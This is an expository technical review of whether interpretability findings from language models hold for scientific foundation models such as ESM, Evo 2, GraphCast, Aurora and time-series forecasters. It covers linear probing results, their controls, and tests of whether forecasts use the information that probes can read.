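# Do language-model interpretability findings carry over to scientific foundation models?

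## Scientific foundation models and the assumptions brought from language models

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on scientific data, such as protein or DNA sequences, gene-expression counts, weather fields or numerical series, and then reused for many tasks. Most borrow heavily from the design of language models and share their main drawback. They often predict very well, but their millions or billions of weights do not show how they make their predictions.

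Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between input and output. Its current tools came out of AI safety work on large models (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, *From Observation to Insight*, 2026). Researchers have applied them to scientific models since 2020, mostly since 2024. Each tool rests on an assumption about how networks store and use information, and researchers formed these assumptions largely from studying models trained on text. If the assumptions also hold for a network trained only on proteins or air pressure, they are probably true of neural networks in general. If not, they may be partly specific to language, which matters to anyone who relies on them to argue that an AI system is safe.

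### What the models take in and predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. ESM-2, a protein language model, treats each amino acid as one token, the basic unit of a model's input. Its developers hid some of the amino acids in natural sequences and trained the network to predict them. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) explains that this suits biology because the raw sequences supply the training targets, whereas laboratory labels are scarce and laborious to produce. ESM-3 adds tokens for a protein's structure and function, so a user can supply part of a structure and get back a sequence that fits it. ESM-C, the most recent of the family, returns to training on sequence alone, without labels for binding sites or folds. *ESMC 600M*, a model card from Biohub, the research organisation that distributes the model, lists versions with 300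 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters, trained on sequences from about 2.4 billion clusters of related proteins.

Evo 2 takes a stretch of genome and outputs probabilities for the next nucleotide, which is one of four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* compares this objective directly to a language model's next-word prediction. The larger of Evo 2's two versions has 40 billion parameters. According to *From rules to foundation models*, a review of methods for designing gene-silencing RNA, Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides and can take in a million at once.

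Geneformer and scGPT work on single-cell data, which records how many RNA copies of each gene were found in a cell. A cell has no word order, so each model needs a way to turn these counts into tokens. Geneformer lists the genes from most to least expressed and drops the counts, so only a gene's rank reflects its expression. scGPT keeps a rough magnitude by pairing each gene with a binned expression value. Accordingly, Geneformer learns to identify genes hidden from the ranked list, while scGPT learns to predict hidden expression values.

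Weather models use data that mostly doesn't resemble text. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. A state consists of 227 variables (temperature, wind, humidity and so on, most of them at 37 pressure levels) at each of about a million grid points, or about 235 million numbers in total. An encoder maps the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe, 16 layers pass information along the mesh's edges, and a decoder maps the result back to the grid as a correction to the latest state. Training minimised squared error against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. To make a ten-day forecast, the model runs forty times, feeding its predictions back in as input.

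Aurora is built for the same overall task. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) pretrained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on more than a million hours of forecasts, reconstructions and climate simulations, minimising the absolute error in predicting the next six-hour step. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025) describes how Aurora's encoder compresses the many pressure levels into a few latent levels, which exist only inside the network. The middle of the network is a U-Net, which shrinks the map to coarser resolution in stages and then expands it again.

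The remaining models forecast or fill in numerical series of any origin, from electricity demand to heartbeats, and they differ in how closely they resemble language models. *Chronos* (2024) stays as close as it can. It divides a series by its average absolute value, sorts the scaled numbers into evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15, and trains an ordinary language-model architecture to predict the next bin from a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. If a series has an average absolute value of 200, a reading of 300 becomes 1.5 and lands in roughly the 2,250th bin. The training loss ignores the order of the bins. When the correct bin is 2,250, it penalizes probability placed on bin 2,251 exactly as much as probability placed on bin 10, so the network has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean similar things.

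MOMENT uses patches of the time series instead of a vocabulary. In *MOMENT*, Goswami, Szafer and colleagues (2024) cut a series of 512 time steps into 64 patches of eight, hid 30% of the patches and trained the network to reconstruct the hidden values by minimising squared error. TimesFM also uses patches but predicts forwards, as a chatbot's network does. Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) describe a set-up in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* where each patch holds 32 values and the network forecasts the next 128. The field has since moved towards patches. The first Chronos used word-like bins, but *Timestral* (2026), which introduces a newer family of forecasters, describes Chronos-2 as a patch-based model that outputs quantiles, the thresholds below which future values should fall with a given probability.

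### Inside the network

The 600-million-parameter ESM-C represents a protein of 300 amino acids as a table with 300 rows, one per amino acid, and about a thousand columns of numbers. At first, each row records little more than which amino acid is at that position. Each of the model's 36 layers then adds something to the numbers already in the table.

Attention heads and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) do the adding. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between rows. A head computes how relevant every other row is to a given row, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to that row. The MLP works on each row separately and contains a few thousand neurons. Roughly, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the row's entries, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the row in proportion to the result.

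The *hidden state* of a position is its row after a given layer. The *residual stream* is the running row that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. After the last layer, an output layer converts each row into probabilities for the amino acids.

What a row stands for changes from model to model, and with it the kind of fact that anyone could hope to find there.

| Model | One hidden state belongs to |
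|---|---|
| ESM-2, ESM-3, ESM-C | one amino acid |
| Evo 2 | one nucleotide |
| Geneformer, scGPT | one gene in one cell |
| GraphCast | one node of the mesh around the globe |
| Aurora | one patch of the map at one latent level |
| Chronos | one time step |
| MOMENT | eight consecutive time steps |
| TimesFM | 32 consecutive time steps |

The hidden states can be large. *Benchmarking genomic foundation models for binary classification of gene fusion breakpoints* extracted vectors of 4,096 numbers per nucleotide from the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. Terms can also differ in meaning from language-model work, where a "neuron" is usually a unit inside the MLP. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, use the word for a single number in GraphCast's hidden state.

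### Five assumptions and how each could fail

*Linear readability* is the assumption that a concept is a direction in hidden-state space, so that a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on hidden states) can recover it. The idea goes back to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues noticed that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman" in the word vectors of an early language model. Elhage and colleagues put it in its modern form in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version even for language models, which arrange the days of the week in a circle.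 The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable because one good example satisfies it. A usable test must specify the model, layer, concept and data in advance. In such a test, linear readability fails if a linear probe misses a concept that a non-linear probe finds in the same hidden states. If both probes miss it, the concept may be absent.

*Superposition* is the assumption that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. It was proposed to explain why researchers who tried to read networks neuron by neuron kept finding neurons that responded to several unrelated things. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed how this can happen in small artificial networks. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 perpendicular directions but for vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, so a network can store extra features with some interference, which stays low as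 long as few features are active at once. Superposition is the usual reason for using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The assumption would fail in a scientific model that had no more features than hidden-state dimensions and stored them in non-overlapping directions.

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist took hidden states from the middle layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and fed them directly into its output layer. This produced plausible next words well before the last layer, and the predictions improved in later layers. The method is now called the logit lens, and the assumption behind it is *iterative refinement*, the idea that each layer improves a running prediction that can be decoded before the last layer. The spreadsheet picture makes this plausible, since every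 layer adds to the same row instead of starting a new one. A scientific model would be evidence against the assumption if the predictions decoded from its middle layers were noise, or got worse with depth, until the last layers abruptly produced the answer.

The best-known evidence for *reusable components*, the idea that the same kinds of parts recur across models and tasks, is the induction head. Anthropic researchers described this type of attention head in 2021 and 2022 and found it in language models of many sizes. When a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head attends to the word that followed "Mrs" the first time and raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. Proteins, genomes and electricity demand all contain repeats, so such a component could also be useful in models of them. The assumption fails if models that handle repeats equally well use different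 mechanisms to do it, because researchers would then have to analyze every new model from scratch.

The last assumption, *causal use*, holds that the model uses the information found in a hidden state to produce its output, so editing that information changes the output accordingly. A probe alone cannot establish this, because it shows only that the information is present, and the information may be an unused by-product of something else. Lee and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues with separating the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. In the best-known demonstration in a language model, also from 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to mention the bridge. In a scientific model, causal use fails when an edit along the concept's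 direction leaves the forecast unchanged or changes it no more sensibly than a random edit of the same size.

### Where text may be a poor guide

The most obvious difference is the vocabulary. *Protein Language Models Diverge from Natural Language* (Hart, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the slightly more than 20 tokens of a typical protein model with Llama's 32,000. A choice among 32,000 tokens can carry about 15 bits of information, a choice among 20 amino acids a little over 4, and a choice among four nucleotides 2. These figures understate the loss for interpretability. A language model's vocabulary includes words for many of the concepts the model might represent, so a prediction decoded halfway through the model can be informative in itself. No nucleotide means "start of a gene", so Evo 2's output layer can express what the model represents about genes only through the relative probabilities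 of A, C, G and T.

GraphCast, Aurora, MOMENT and TimesFM have no output vocabulary, which weakens one of the better theoretical reasons for expecting their concepts to be linearly readable. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2024, as described by Lee and colleagues, that language models develop linear structure partly because of their standard training set-up, which combines a softmax that turns scores into probabilities over tokens with a loss on the probability of the correct token. Even in a language model, this argument applies only to the last layer, and it does not apply to a network trained on squared error in temperature and wind. Such a network may still represent concepts linearly, but for some other reason.

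The language models behind chatbots process text left to right, so a hidden state depends only on the current token and those before it. ESM-2, ESM-C, MOMENT and Chronos-2 are bidirectional. In a bidirectional time-series model, the hidden state for January can already contain information from June, so "what the model had computed by this point in the series" has no clear meaning. The standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, also needs revising for bidirectional models. Evo 2 does run in one direction, but that may suit DNA poorly. *Transformer models in genomics*, a review, calls one-directional processing ill-suited to DNA because both strands and both flanks of a site carry information.

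Some interpretability methods need components that a scientific model lacks. GraphCast has no attention heads to inspect because each node updates from its neighbours along fixed edges. Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena, replaces most attention with long convolutions, which are weighted sums along the sequence. Aurora uses attention only within local windows of the map, as *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) explains, so a single head cannot link distant regions the way a language model's head can link distant words. Aurora's U-Net also lacks a single residual stream that keeps the same shape throughout. When the network shrinks the map, it merges several positions into one, so a hidden state from the middle of the network no longer has the shape that the output layer expects.

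Features can also be harder to define in scientific data than in language. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that concepts in language already come described in language. Specialists disagree, however, about what counts as a coherent object in a moving fluid: some define it by what drifts together, others by how much it compresses the data or how well it predicts what follows. This matters because a probe can only look for something that someone has thought to define. For example, linear probes on a small network trained on move records of the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying the piece on a square as black or white. Accuracy rose to 99% when Nanda and colleagues instead used probes to classify the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. People know Othello well enough to try the second distinction, but they may not yet have thought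 of the equivalent one for gene regulation.

Scientific data also have quirks that are less common in text. Cai and colleagues note that protein databases contain many near-duplicates from related species and cover a few well-studied lineages far better than the rest. Expression counts partly reflect the laboratory platform that produced them. A feature that seems to track a biological function may instead track a branch of the evolutionary tree or a make of sequencing machine.

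### Measured facts to check against

Scientific models do have one large advantage, though, because researchers can often check their interpretations against independent measurements. When a researcher labels a direction in a language model "deception", hardly any independent measurements exist to test that label. For protein models, such measurements are plentiful. The Protein Data Bank holds more than 250,000 experimentally determined structures, and the ProteinGym benchmark collects more than 200 experiments that each measured the effects of many mutations on one protein. MacMillan and Ouellette could compare features inside GraphCast with sea-ice records, which the model never receives as input, and with storm outlines that volunteers had drawn on historical weather maps. They could also check whether an edited forecast still obeyed the balance of forces in the atmosphere. For time-series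 models, the correct values can be known exactly, because a researcher can generate a series with a chosen trend and period and then look for those two numbers in the hidden states.

A mismatch between what is found in a model and established science is harder to interpret than a match. Posner and colleagues argue that interpretability is about the model and not the world, and a model can predict well without having learned the textbook mechanism. If no probe finds a physical law in a network, the method may have failed, or the network may not have learned the law. Similarly, because annotation databases are incomplete, a feature that matches no known annotation could be noise or undiscovered biology, and checking the databases cannot show which.

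Even a match needs a control, because much of the structure in scientific data is present before a model learns anything. Weather inputs, for example, already contain the cycle of day and night. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore repeated their analysis on a GraphCast with random weights and found features that respond to daily and seasonal cycles there too.

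## What linear probes can read from hidden states

A linear probe is about the simplest model anyone can fit to a network's hidden states. To find out whether Evo 2 represents some property of a stretch of DNA, researchers run labelled sequences through the network, save the hidden states from one layer and fit a logistic regression to them. For a hidden state *h*, the probe outputs the probability

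p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where *w* has one weight for each entry of *h*. For the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, fitting the probe means choosing 4,097 numbers (4,096 weights and *b*) while the network's own weights stay fixed. If the property is a quantity, such as wind speed, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, w · h + b. Either way, *w* is the candidate direction for the concept.

For probes that predict a yes-or-no label, precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. ROC-AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. For probes that predict a quantity, R² is the share of variance the probe explains, and it drops below zero when the probe does worse than always predicting the average.

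A high probe score alone is weak evidence that a network has learned a quantity, because the quantity may be easy to predict without the network. A probe that recovers temperature from a weather model, for example, may only be recovering a number that the researcher fed in. Researchers can check for this by fitting a comparable model to the raw inputs and seeing whether the probe on the hidden states predicts better. A second control fits the probe to the same network with random weights. An untrained network still computes thousands of combinations of its inputs, and a linear probe can often predict the quantity from them, so only the improvement over the untrained network reflects training.

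The choice of test data matters just as much. Neighbouring grid points have nearly the same weather, and two strains of a bacterium share most of their genes. If a random split puts such similar examples in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by memorising. Careful studies therefore hold out whole regions, years, species or series.

### Aurora, one location at a time

In *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, Richards and Balan (2025) fitted logistic regressions to the output of Aurora's encoder to predict whether a location was land or sea, whether its temperature exceeded a high percentile for Europe, and whether its K-index, a standard measure of thunderstorm potential, exceeded a threshold.

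The probe for land and sea had precision and recall above 99.7%. For heat, recall fell as the events became rarer, from 95% at the 75th percentile to 92% at the 90th, 88% at the 95th and 80% at the 99th. Recall for instability fell less, from 98% at a K-index threshold of 20 to 92% at 35. The decline for heat is not visible in the probe's accuracy, which rose from 95.7% to 99.0% as the threshold went up. The published scores imply that only about 3% of points were extreme at the 99th percentile, so a classifier that never predicted extreme heat would have been right about 97% of the time.

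Richards and Balan interpret the decline as a limit on how well Aurora captures rare extremes, but it could also come from the probe. A logistic regression fitted to few positive examples tends to predict few positives, and lowering its cut-off might recover many of the missed cases, with some loss of precision. A ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

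A bigger problem is that Aurora receives all three answers, or their ingredients, as input. The land–sea mask is one of the encoder's input fields, and so is surface temperature. The K-index is a sum of temperatures and dew points at three pressure levels:

K = (T₈₅₀ − T₅₀₀) + Td₈₅₀ − (T₇₀₀ − Td₇₀₀)

The study covers ten time steps in July 2024 and reports no comparison with raw inputs or an untrained network, and no test on a held-out region or year. It shows that these quantities remain linearly readable after the encoder compresses 13 pressure levels into three latent ones. This is useful because compression could have removed that linear structure, but it doesn't show that Aurora learned anything about heatwaves or thunderstorms.

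Some evidence suggests that Aurora's latent states hold more than a copy of the input. In *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, small decoders on the frozen network predicted hydrological and energy variables absent from pretraining, and were most accurate for those that correlated with the pretraining variables. However, the decoders were non-linear, so their success is little evidence of whether the latent states encode these variables as linear directions.

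### Why storms disappeared behind the seasons

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* seems to contradict the probing results. It examined hidden states at the U-Net bottleneck of a small version of Aurora, using weather over the United States in 2005. For each sample, it pooled the hidden states across the whole region into their mean, standard deviation and root mean square. It then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. The first component separated winter from summer and accounted for 24% of the variance, but storms did not form a separate cluster. When projected onto the line from the average calm day to the average stormy day, calm and stormy samples differed but overlapped.

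Pooling must explain part of this. If a storm covers 2% of a region and moves the hidden states there by one unit, the regional mean moves by only 0.02. Summer moves the states across the whole region, so averaging doesn't shrink its effect in the same way. The standard deviation keeps some trace of a local extreme, but not its location or shape.

The study's negative result also partly reflects its method of analysis. PCA ignores labels, so it will find the seasons before the storms whenever seasons cause more variation, even if a storm direction exists. Two groups can also overlap along the line between their averages and still be separable along another direction. The study never trained a classifier to separate stormy days from calm ones, so its conclusion that storms are not linearly separable is stronger than its evidence. A classifier would not have settled much either, with only 17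 stormy days and 30 calm ones. Each day was represented by far more numbers than there were days, so some direction would separate almost any labelling.

PCA gives very different results without the pooling. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Bevlich and Craig, 2026) presents an open-source viewer for the hidden states of GraphCast. The user circles a weather feature on the map, and the tool runs PCA on the mesh nodes inside the circle and colours the whole globe by the resulting component. The nodes all come from the same moment, so the season cannot dominate the component. Circling a low-pressure trough over North America in March 2016 produced a component with a negative and a positive lobe at each trough across the northern mid-latitudes. A day later, the lobes had moved with the low pressure. Circling a region over the Sahel produced a component that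 resembled the global map of specific humidity, although the match weakened towards 50° latitude.

These are preliminary case studies that rely on comparing maps by eye. Humidity is also an input to GraphCast, and the lobes were weaker and tilted the other way in a June example. But the case studies show how much the choice of samples determines which direction ranks highest.

A better-controlled experiment also averaged the hidden states but avoided diluting the storm's signal. In *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm*, Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026) trained a small network on patches of atmosphere that follow moving storm systems of the South Asian monsoon, so the system always fills much of the frame. Linear probes on the averaged hidden states recovered the patch averages of the five input fields, with R² ranging from 0.67 for east–west wind to 0.85 for geopotential, which reflects the height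 of a pressure surface. A tuned non-linear probe raised R² by at most 0.02. The test data came from years after the pretraining period. The five probe directions were close to perpendicular.

Rare events were still hard to predict. A probe for whether the coming week would include a day of widespread heavy rain reached a ROC-AUC of only 0.67. This is a stricter test than any in the Aurora studies, because the network had never received rainfall data and the probe had to predict future rain. Anirudh and colleagues also probed the trained network and an untrained one for average rainfall on coming days, and training raised R² by 0.13.

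Pooling probably explains why seasonal differences hid storms in Aurora's hidden states, but unpooled states don't necessarily represent storms along a single direction. MacMillan and Ouellette report that sparse autoencoders found a cyclone feature in GraphCast's unpooled states. However, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) found that a cyclone's location, intensity and pressure structure were each spread over several features.

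### Time series: simple patterns early, mixtures badly

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, probed Chronos and MOMENT with seven kinds of artificial series with known parameters. In AR(1) series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous value plus noise, and the probe's target was that fraction. The other kinds were trends, random walks, sudden jumps in level, sudden changes in noise size, sums of sine waves, and sine waves with an unevenly stretched time axis. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over each series and used linear regression to predict the parameter that generated the series from that average.

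Most concepts, including the AR(1) fraction, the slope of a trend and jumps in level, were readable by the second layer and became only slightly easier to read after that. Changes in the size of the noise kept getting easier to read in deeper layers. Sums of sine waves and stretched waves were the hardest to read. Probe errors were lower for Chronos than for MOMENT throughout.

Pandey and colleagues did not include a raw-input baseline or an untrained network, so this ranking may reflect how easily each concept can be computed from the input more than what the networks learned. A linear regression on the raw series could estimate the size of a jump, which is roughly the average of the late values minus the average of the early ones. The frequency of a wave with an unknown starting point is not a weighted sum of its values, so a network has to transform the series nonlinearly before a linear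 probe can read the frequency.

Real series mix these concepts. Pandey and colleagues made mixtures by adding two kinds of series together or splicing a stretch of one into the other, then applied the probes they had fitted to the pure kinds. The probes were less accurate on the mixtures, which they attributed to interference between concepts. Yet in most layers, the hidden state of a mixture pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the two pure hidden states. The main exception was sine waves combined with a jump in level.

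These two findings are compatible. If the mixture's hidden state is h₁ + h₂, the probe for the first concept outputs

w · (h₁ + h₂) + b = (w · h₁ + b) + w · h₂

The bracketed term is the correct answer, and the last term is the error introduced by the second concept. For the probe to keep working, the concepts' hidden states must add, and the second concept's hidden state must have no component along *w*.

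In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) ran the missing controls on Toto, a network that forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as response times and disk usage. They probed for four labels: how often a system takes the measurement, what type of measurement it is, what kind of software or hardware it comes from, and how many parallel series belong together. As baselines, they trained four non-linear models on the raw input, probed Toto with random weights, and shuffled the labels to find the score for guessing. They kept test series out of training and repeated everything on five splits. The table gives macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results.

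| Label | Toto | Best model on raw input | Untrained Toto | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement frequency | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.486 |
| Measurement type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.321 |
| Source | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.317 |
| Number of parallel series | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.217 |

Only the first two labels are clearly easier to read from Toto than from the data. In the last row, the probe scores 0.471 against 0.217 for guessing, but a small network trained on the raw input scores 0.961, which shows why probe results need a raw-input baseline. One likely reason for the gap is again pooling, since the probe averages over the parallel series and so loses information about how many there are. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the raw-input models were non-linear but had only 500 series to learn from. MOMENT also beat its own untrained version on the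 first three labels, though by smaller margins, such as 0.632 to 0.556 for measurement frequency.

Probes of Toto also did poorly on extremes and unfamiliar data. A probe for the largest upcoming spike reached an R² of 0.11, no better than a regression on six summary statistics of the latest input. Another probe estimated how far parallel series would shift together. On other kinds of series, such as electricity prices, retail sales and weather records, its average R² was −0.9 for one collection of datasets and −17.7 for another. Mavani and colleagues point out that Toto may still represent this property in the new data, along a direction that a refitted probe could find. They separately tested whether moving a readout moves the forecast.

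### Evo 2 probes as a screening tool

In biosecurity, a probe can itself be the safety tool. Metagenomic data contain DNA from all the organisms in a sample, and public-health laboratories want to find worrying genes in it quickly. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 to flag genes for antimicrobial resistance. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether Evo 2 uses the information, as long as the probe reads it reliably.

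A linear probe that averaged its scores over a DNA region reached a ROC-AUC of 0.888. An attention probe, which learns to weight some positions more than others, reached 0.977. The two probes were also trained on different labels, so pooling doesn't account for all of the gain. Still, a gene that fills only part of a region poses the same problem as a storm that covers only part of a map. For bacterial virulence, a linear probe scored 0.833. The resistance probe kept its performance on simulated short fragments with sequencing errors, scoring 0.898 without refitting.

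Guntoro and colleagues paired each resistance gene with a harmless gene of similar length and composition from the same genome, and kept each genome entirely in either the training or the test set. For virulence, they kept each species entirely in one set. They did not report results for an untrained network or a separate baseline on the raw sequence.

A raw-sequence baseline can be hard to beat in genomics. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compared five DNA models with the frequencies of all possible six-nucleotide strings. Across 57 classification tasks, these frequencies beat the final-layer states of the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 52. They beat NTv3, another DNA model, on only 13, so hidden states can add a good deal, but not in every model. This doesn't overturn the screening result, which used a larger Evo 2 and an earlier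 layer.

Counts of short strings also generalize poorly across species. In *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), a method based on these counts had F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.71 when predicting resistance in unfamiliar species. Classifiers on pooled embeddings reached 0.948 on one such test, and a version that preserved local patterns reached 0.982. Those classifiers were not linear, but the result suggests that the embeddings contain more general information than composition.

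Two limits matter for actual use. First, the screening tests contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas dangerous genes are rare in most samples. If one region in a thousand is a true hit, a screen that catches 90% of hits and wrongly flags 10% of everything else will raise about 110 false alarms for each true hit it catches. That rate is acceptable for a first-pass filter only if a second test follows. Second, a probe scored just 0.599 on artificial DNA sequences generated by a related model. The labels came from the prompts, and nobody had confirmed what the generated genes do, so the low score may be due as much to wrong labels as to a poor probe.

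### Where linear readability held

The scores deserve very different amounts of trust, because few studies ran all the controls.

| Study | Raw-input baseline | Untrained network | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Balan | no | no | no separate region or year |
| *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* | no | no | no, only resampling |
| Tempest and colleagues | no | no | no, only other dates by eye |
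| Anirudh and colleagues | no | yes, for future rain | later years |
| Pandey and colleagues | no | no | a fifth of the generated series |
| Mavani and colleagues | yes | yes | whole series |
| Guntoro and colleagues | matched negatives only | no | whole genomes or species, except for generated DNA |
| Civale and colleagues | yes | no | the benchmark's test sets |

Linear probes worked best on common properties that vary smoothly, such as temperature, wind, humidity and the slope of a trend. The most direct evidence that concepts are stored linearly comes from comparing linear and non-linear probes on the same hidden states. In the monsoon network the difference was negligible. Among the five DNA models, Civale and colleagues found that a non-linear classifier was slightly better for two, a linear one was slightly better for another, and there was no significant difference for the other two.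 Networks trained on squared error or on DNA sequences therefore store many concepts as directions, even though the theoretical argument from language-model training does not cover all of these networks.

Linear probes do worse on rare events, but the evidence doesn't show that networks store these events non-linearly. The probes could just as well have missed heat extremes, heavy rain and spikes because of too few examples, because of pooling, or because the network never had the information. Frequencies and stretched waves are better candidates for non-linear storage, which a non-linear probe on the same layers would test.

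Probes failed most clearly on composite concepts, more because they generalized poorly than because no direction existed. Probes fitted to pure series lost accuracy on mixtures. Similarly, a probe fitted to computer measurements was worse than useless on electricity, sales and weather data. The Evo 2 probes show that a direction can carry over to new species and shorter fragments, but only testing on the new data could show this.

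## Whether forecasts and predictions use what probes can read

A probe may recover the slope of a rising series from a network's hidden states even if the network forecasts a flat line. To find out whether the forecast reflects the slope, researchers have to change the slope and see whether the forecast changes as it should.

### Two histories with the same noise

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, built such a test for nine pretrained forecasters with frozen weights. For a linear trend, they generated a history, usually of 256 steps, from a baseline, a slope and random noise, then generated a second with the same baseline and noise but a slightly different slope. The law that generated each history also determines its future. The difference between the two futures is the reference change, Δy, and the difference between the model's two 16-step forecasts is the change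 it made, Δŷ. Some laws include random shocks after the forecast begins, which no forecaster could anticipate, so Yang and colleagues set those shocks to zero.

The aligned gain measures how much of the reference change appears in the forecast:

u = ⟨C(Δŷ), C(Δy)⟩ / ‖C(Δy)‖²

Here C subtracts a series' average over the forecast steps, and the angle brackets denote the dot product of two series over those steps. The denominator is the sum of squares of the centred reference change.

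Suppose, using invented numbers, that the steeper history should raise a four-step forecast by 1, 2, 3 and 4, but the model raises it by 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Subtracting each set's average leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the reference, and −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the model. The products of the paired values add up to 2.5, and the squares of the reference values add up to 5. The gain is 2.5/5 = 0.5, so the model's forecast had half of the extra slope it should have had. A model that raised all four steps by 2.5 would score 0, and one that added the same half slope in the wrong direction would score −0.5.

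Noise can hide part of a change even from an ideal forecaster. Yang and colleagues therefore divided the model's gain by that of a reference forecaster, which receives the same history plus the law, the noise level and the other parameters. If the reference gain is 0.8, a model gain of 0.5 gives a normalised response of about 0.63.

They scored the probes in a similar way. *Accessibility* is the ratio

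D = r / r*

where r is the correlation between a linear probe's estimate and the true parameter, and r* is the correlation that an ideal estimator achieves with the same extra information.

The result depends on what the forecast is compared with. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) had already varied one parameter at a time under fixed noise, but they compared a statistic of the forecast with the same statistic of the history. By this measure, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 both overestimated persistence, the tendency of a value to carry over to the next step. However, a good point forecast of a noisy series is smoother than the series, so even an ideal forecast could look too persistent. Comparing the change in the forecast with the expected change in future values avoids this problem.

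### High accessibility, weak response

Yang and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could identify which of thirteen laws was behind a series, and it usually could. The laws include trends, oscillations, mean reversion and short pulses. The main comparison between accessibility and response uses seven of these laws, each with one varying parameter, which gives 63 combinations of model and parameter.

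Accessibility exceeded 0.95 in 42 of the 63 combinations, but the median normalised response was 0.46, and only 15 combinations came within 20% of the reference. Of the 42 with high accessibility, 20 had a response below 0.5, and five of those 20 changed the forecast in the wrong direction. The table shows two of the seven parameters.

| Model | Trend slope: accessibility | Trend slope: response | Pulse width: accessibility | Pulse width: response |
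|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Toto | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Sundial | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| TTM-R2 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

The slope results are the most striking, but they are weak evidence of what the networks compute. A linear probe on the raw series recovers the slope almost perfectly, so an accessibility of 1.00 may mean only that the network preserved its input. Pulse width is a better test because linear probes fail to recover it from the raw series. All nine networks made it linearly readable through their own processing, yet none had a response above 0.62.

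Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL responded to trends in the opposite direction from the one expected. A probe on Timer-XL correctly identified 96% of trend series, so the reversal doesn't seem to come from confusing trends with other patterns. Even without paired histories, all three networks tend to forecast a fall after a rise. Their forecasts therefore depend on the slope, or on something that varies with it, but not as the law requires. Many real series drift back towards an average, and the networks may have learned to forecast this. The near-zero responses of Moirai and Sundial are therefore better evidence of unused information than the reversals are.

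The gain also excludes changes in the forecast's overall level, which a user might care about. Including them raises the median gain before normalisation from 0.42 to 0.84. The models are weakest at predicting how the change should develop over the forecast.

Accessibility still gives some indication of how a model behaves. For oscillation frequency, accessibility ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, and models with higher values tended to respond more strongly (rank correlation 0.92). Poor accessibility can therefore be a warning sign of a weak response, but a model with near-perfect accessibility may still respond with almost any strength.

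### Causal geometry

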